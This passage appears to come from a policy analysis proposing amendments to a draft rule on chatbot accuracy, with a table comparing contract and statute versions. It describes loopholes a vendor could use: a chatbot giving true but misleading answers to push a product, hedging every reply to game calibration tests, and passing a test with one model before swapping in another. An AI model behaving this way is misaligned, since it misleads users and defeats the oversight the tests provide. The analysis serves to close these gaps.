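A vendor could follow this draft to the letter and still mislead its users. The easiest way is to have the chatbot use only true sentences. Suppose a shop wants to sell more of a phone called the Aria. A customer asks which of the shop's phones has the longest battery life, and the chatbot answers, "The Aria lasts up to 20 hours, and customers love it." Both statements are true, but the shop also sells a phone that lasts 26 hours. The chatbot has stated no false fact and implied no check that it didn't make, so the draft doesn't forbid the answer. It needs a rule on half-truths:

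> *Add to paragraph 3:* An answer is also a breach if it leaves out a fact that the system had or could readily find, and a reasonable user who asked that question would draw a false conclusion from the rest.

The rule doesn't require the chatbot to recite every phone's specifications, because the customer asked about only one feature. The shop could also comply by having the chatbot reply, "I can only give you details of the Aria," since the customer would then know that her question was unanswered. Running the question again without the shop's instructions would help show whether they caused the omission.

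Another vendor could add the same plausible doubt to every answer. For example, a tenants' advice chatbot with no search tool could end each reply with "Housing rules change often, so check your state's website." The sentence is true, appears beside the claim and tells the tenant where to look. If the parties treat it as meaning "likely", the chatbot could still reach the 70% minimum for useful answers. The tester would also have no unhedged claims to collect under paragraph 6, and every full breach would become a minor one. The tenant would not know which answers to check.

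> *Add to paragraph 5:* Hedges on a subject count only if, in testing, the system's hedged answers are wrong at least twice as often as its unhedged ones.

A chatbot that hedges everything has no unhedged answers to compare, so none of its hedges would count. Hedging at random wouldn't work either. Suppose the chatbot answers 1,000 questions, gets 100 wrong and hedges 300 at random. About 30 of the errors would fall among the hedged answers, but the chatbot would need 47 to pass, and the chance of that is less than one in 1,000.

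Real hedges could fail this test too. In *Wrong with Confidence*, the ratio was only 1.6. Failing such hedges seems right, because 40% of the unhedged answers were still wrong.

Finally, a vendor could pass the calibration test with one system and serve customers another, perhaps by switching to a cheaper model a month later. GSA's final clause partly addresses this. It lets the government run its own benchmarks on the system "as deployed and configured for its users", in Zava's summary, and requires the contractor to make best efforts to supply the tools. Zava would try this out during a pilot, because a demonstration on a separate connection to the model wouldn't show how the service itself behaves.

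The same clause requires reasonable efforts to give the buyer access to a replacement model while the old one is still running, for at least 30 days before a major change and 15 before a minor one. An amendment can combine the two ideas and tie the test result to the version tested:

> *Add to paragraph 6:* The tester shall use the system as the deployer configures it for ordinary users. A result lapses when the deployer replaces the model, or changes its settings or instructions in a way that could affect accuracy, unless a comparison on at least 500 questions shows no decline. The deployer shall give the tester access to a new model for 30 days before retiring the old one.

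A comparison takes much less work than a full test, because the tester only has to look at the questions on which one version is right and the other wrong. Suppose there are 35 such questions, and the new version is wrong on 25 of them and the old version on ten. If the versions were equally accurate, a result at least this bad for the new one would occur less than one time in 100, so the tester can be fairly confident that accuracy has declined.

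Some deployers couldn't keep the promise of 30 days' access, because another company decides when to retire the model. GSA's clause only requires such a contractor to pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the new model when it becomes available. A drafter could accept that, but the deployer should then stop offering the chatbot for the listed subjects until the new model has passed the test, so that the public isn't testing it.

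### Which version for a contract and which for a statute

The full amended draft suits a contract. The buyer knows what it will use the chatbot for, so the two sides can agree on the subjects, the answer key and the numbers, and change them at renewal. A vendor that thinks the terms are too strict can decline the work. But a contract normally gives rights only to the parties who signed it, so an agency that wants members of the public to be able to claim for wrong answers must expressly give them that right in the contract.

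A statute should be shorter, because it binds companies that never agreed to it, it has to survive a free-speech challenge, and legislators might not amend it for years.

| Paragraph | In a contract | In a statute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Add the uses the buyer has in mind | Keep |
| 2. False facts | Keep | Keep |
| 3. Basis, with the rule on half-truths | Keep, and require logs of files opened and searches made | Keep |
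| 4. Praise | Keep, and cap the difference between scores for the user's own work and a stranger's | Leave out |
| 5. Hedges, with the twofold test | Keep, and withdraw the protection for the riskiest subjects | Keep, but let the regulator set the ratio |
| 6. Calibration, on the system as deployed | Use any subject with an agreed answer key | Use only facts that official decisions set, such as deadlines and fees |
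| 7. Useful answers | Keep | Replace with a duty to publish refusal rates |
| 8. Correction and notice | Send complaints to the buyer as well as the vendor | Send complaints through the regulator |
| 9. Remedies | Deduct charges from payment, and allow suspension | Limit fines to companies that were careless or missed a published standard, and set a fixed sum for a missed vote |

Paragraph 4 is risky in a statute because a court would have to decide whether a chatbot had been too kind, which is much more a matter of opinion than whether it gave a wrong deadline. Dropping it would lose fairly little, since any false figure in the praise would still breach paragraph 2. Paragraph 7 raises a different problem, because a law requiring private companies to answer questions about elections or medicine would compel them to speak on subjects that some have good reasons to avoid. Publishing the refusal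 rate would let users and buyers choose a more useful product without forcing companies to answer.

The legislature should leave the 92% standard out of the statute, because models improve too quickly. It should direct the regulator to reset the standard every year, using the error rates of the systems then on the market.
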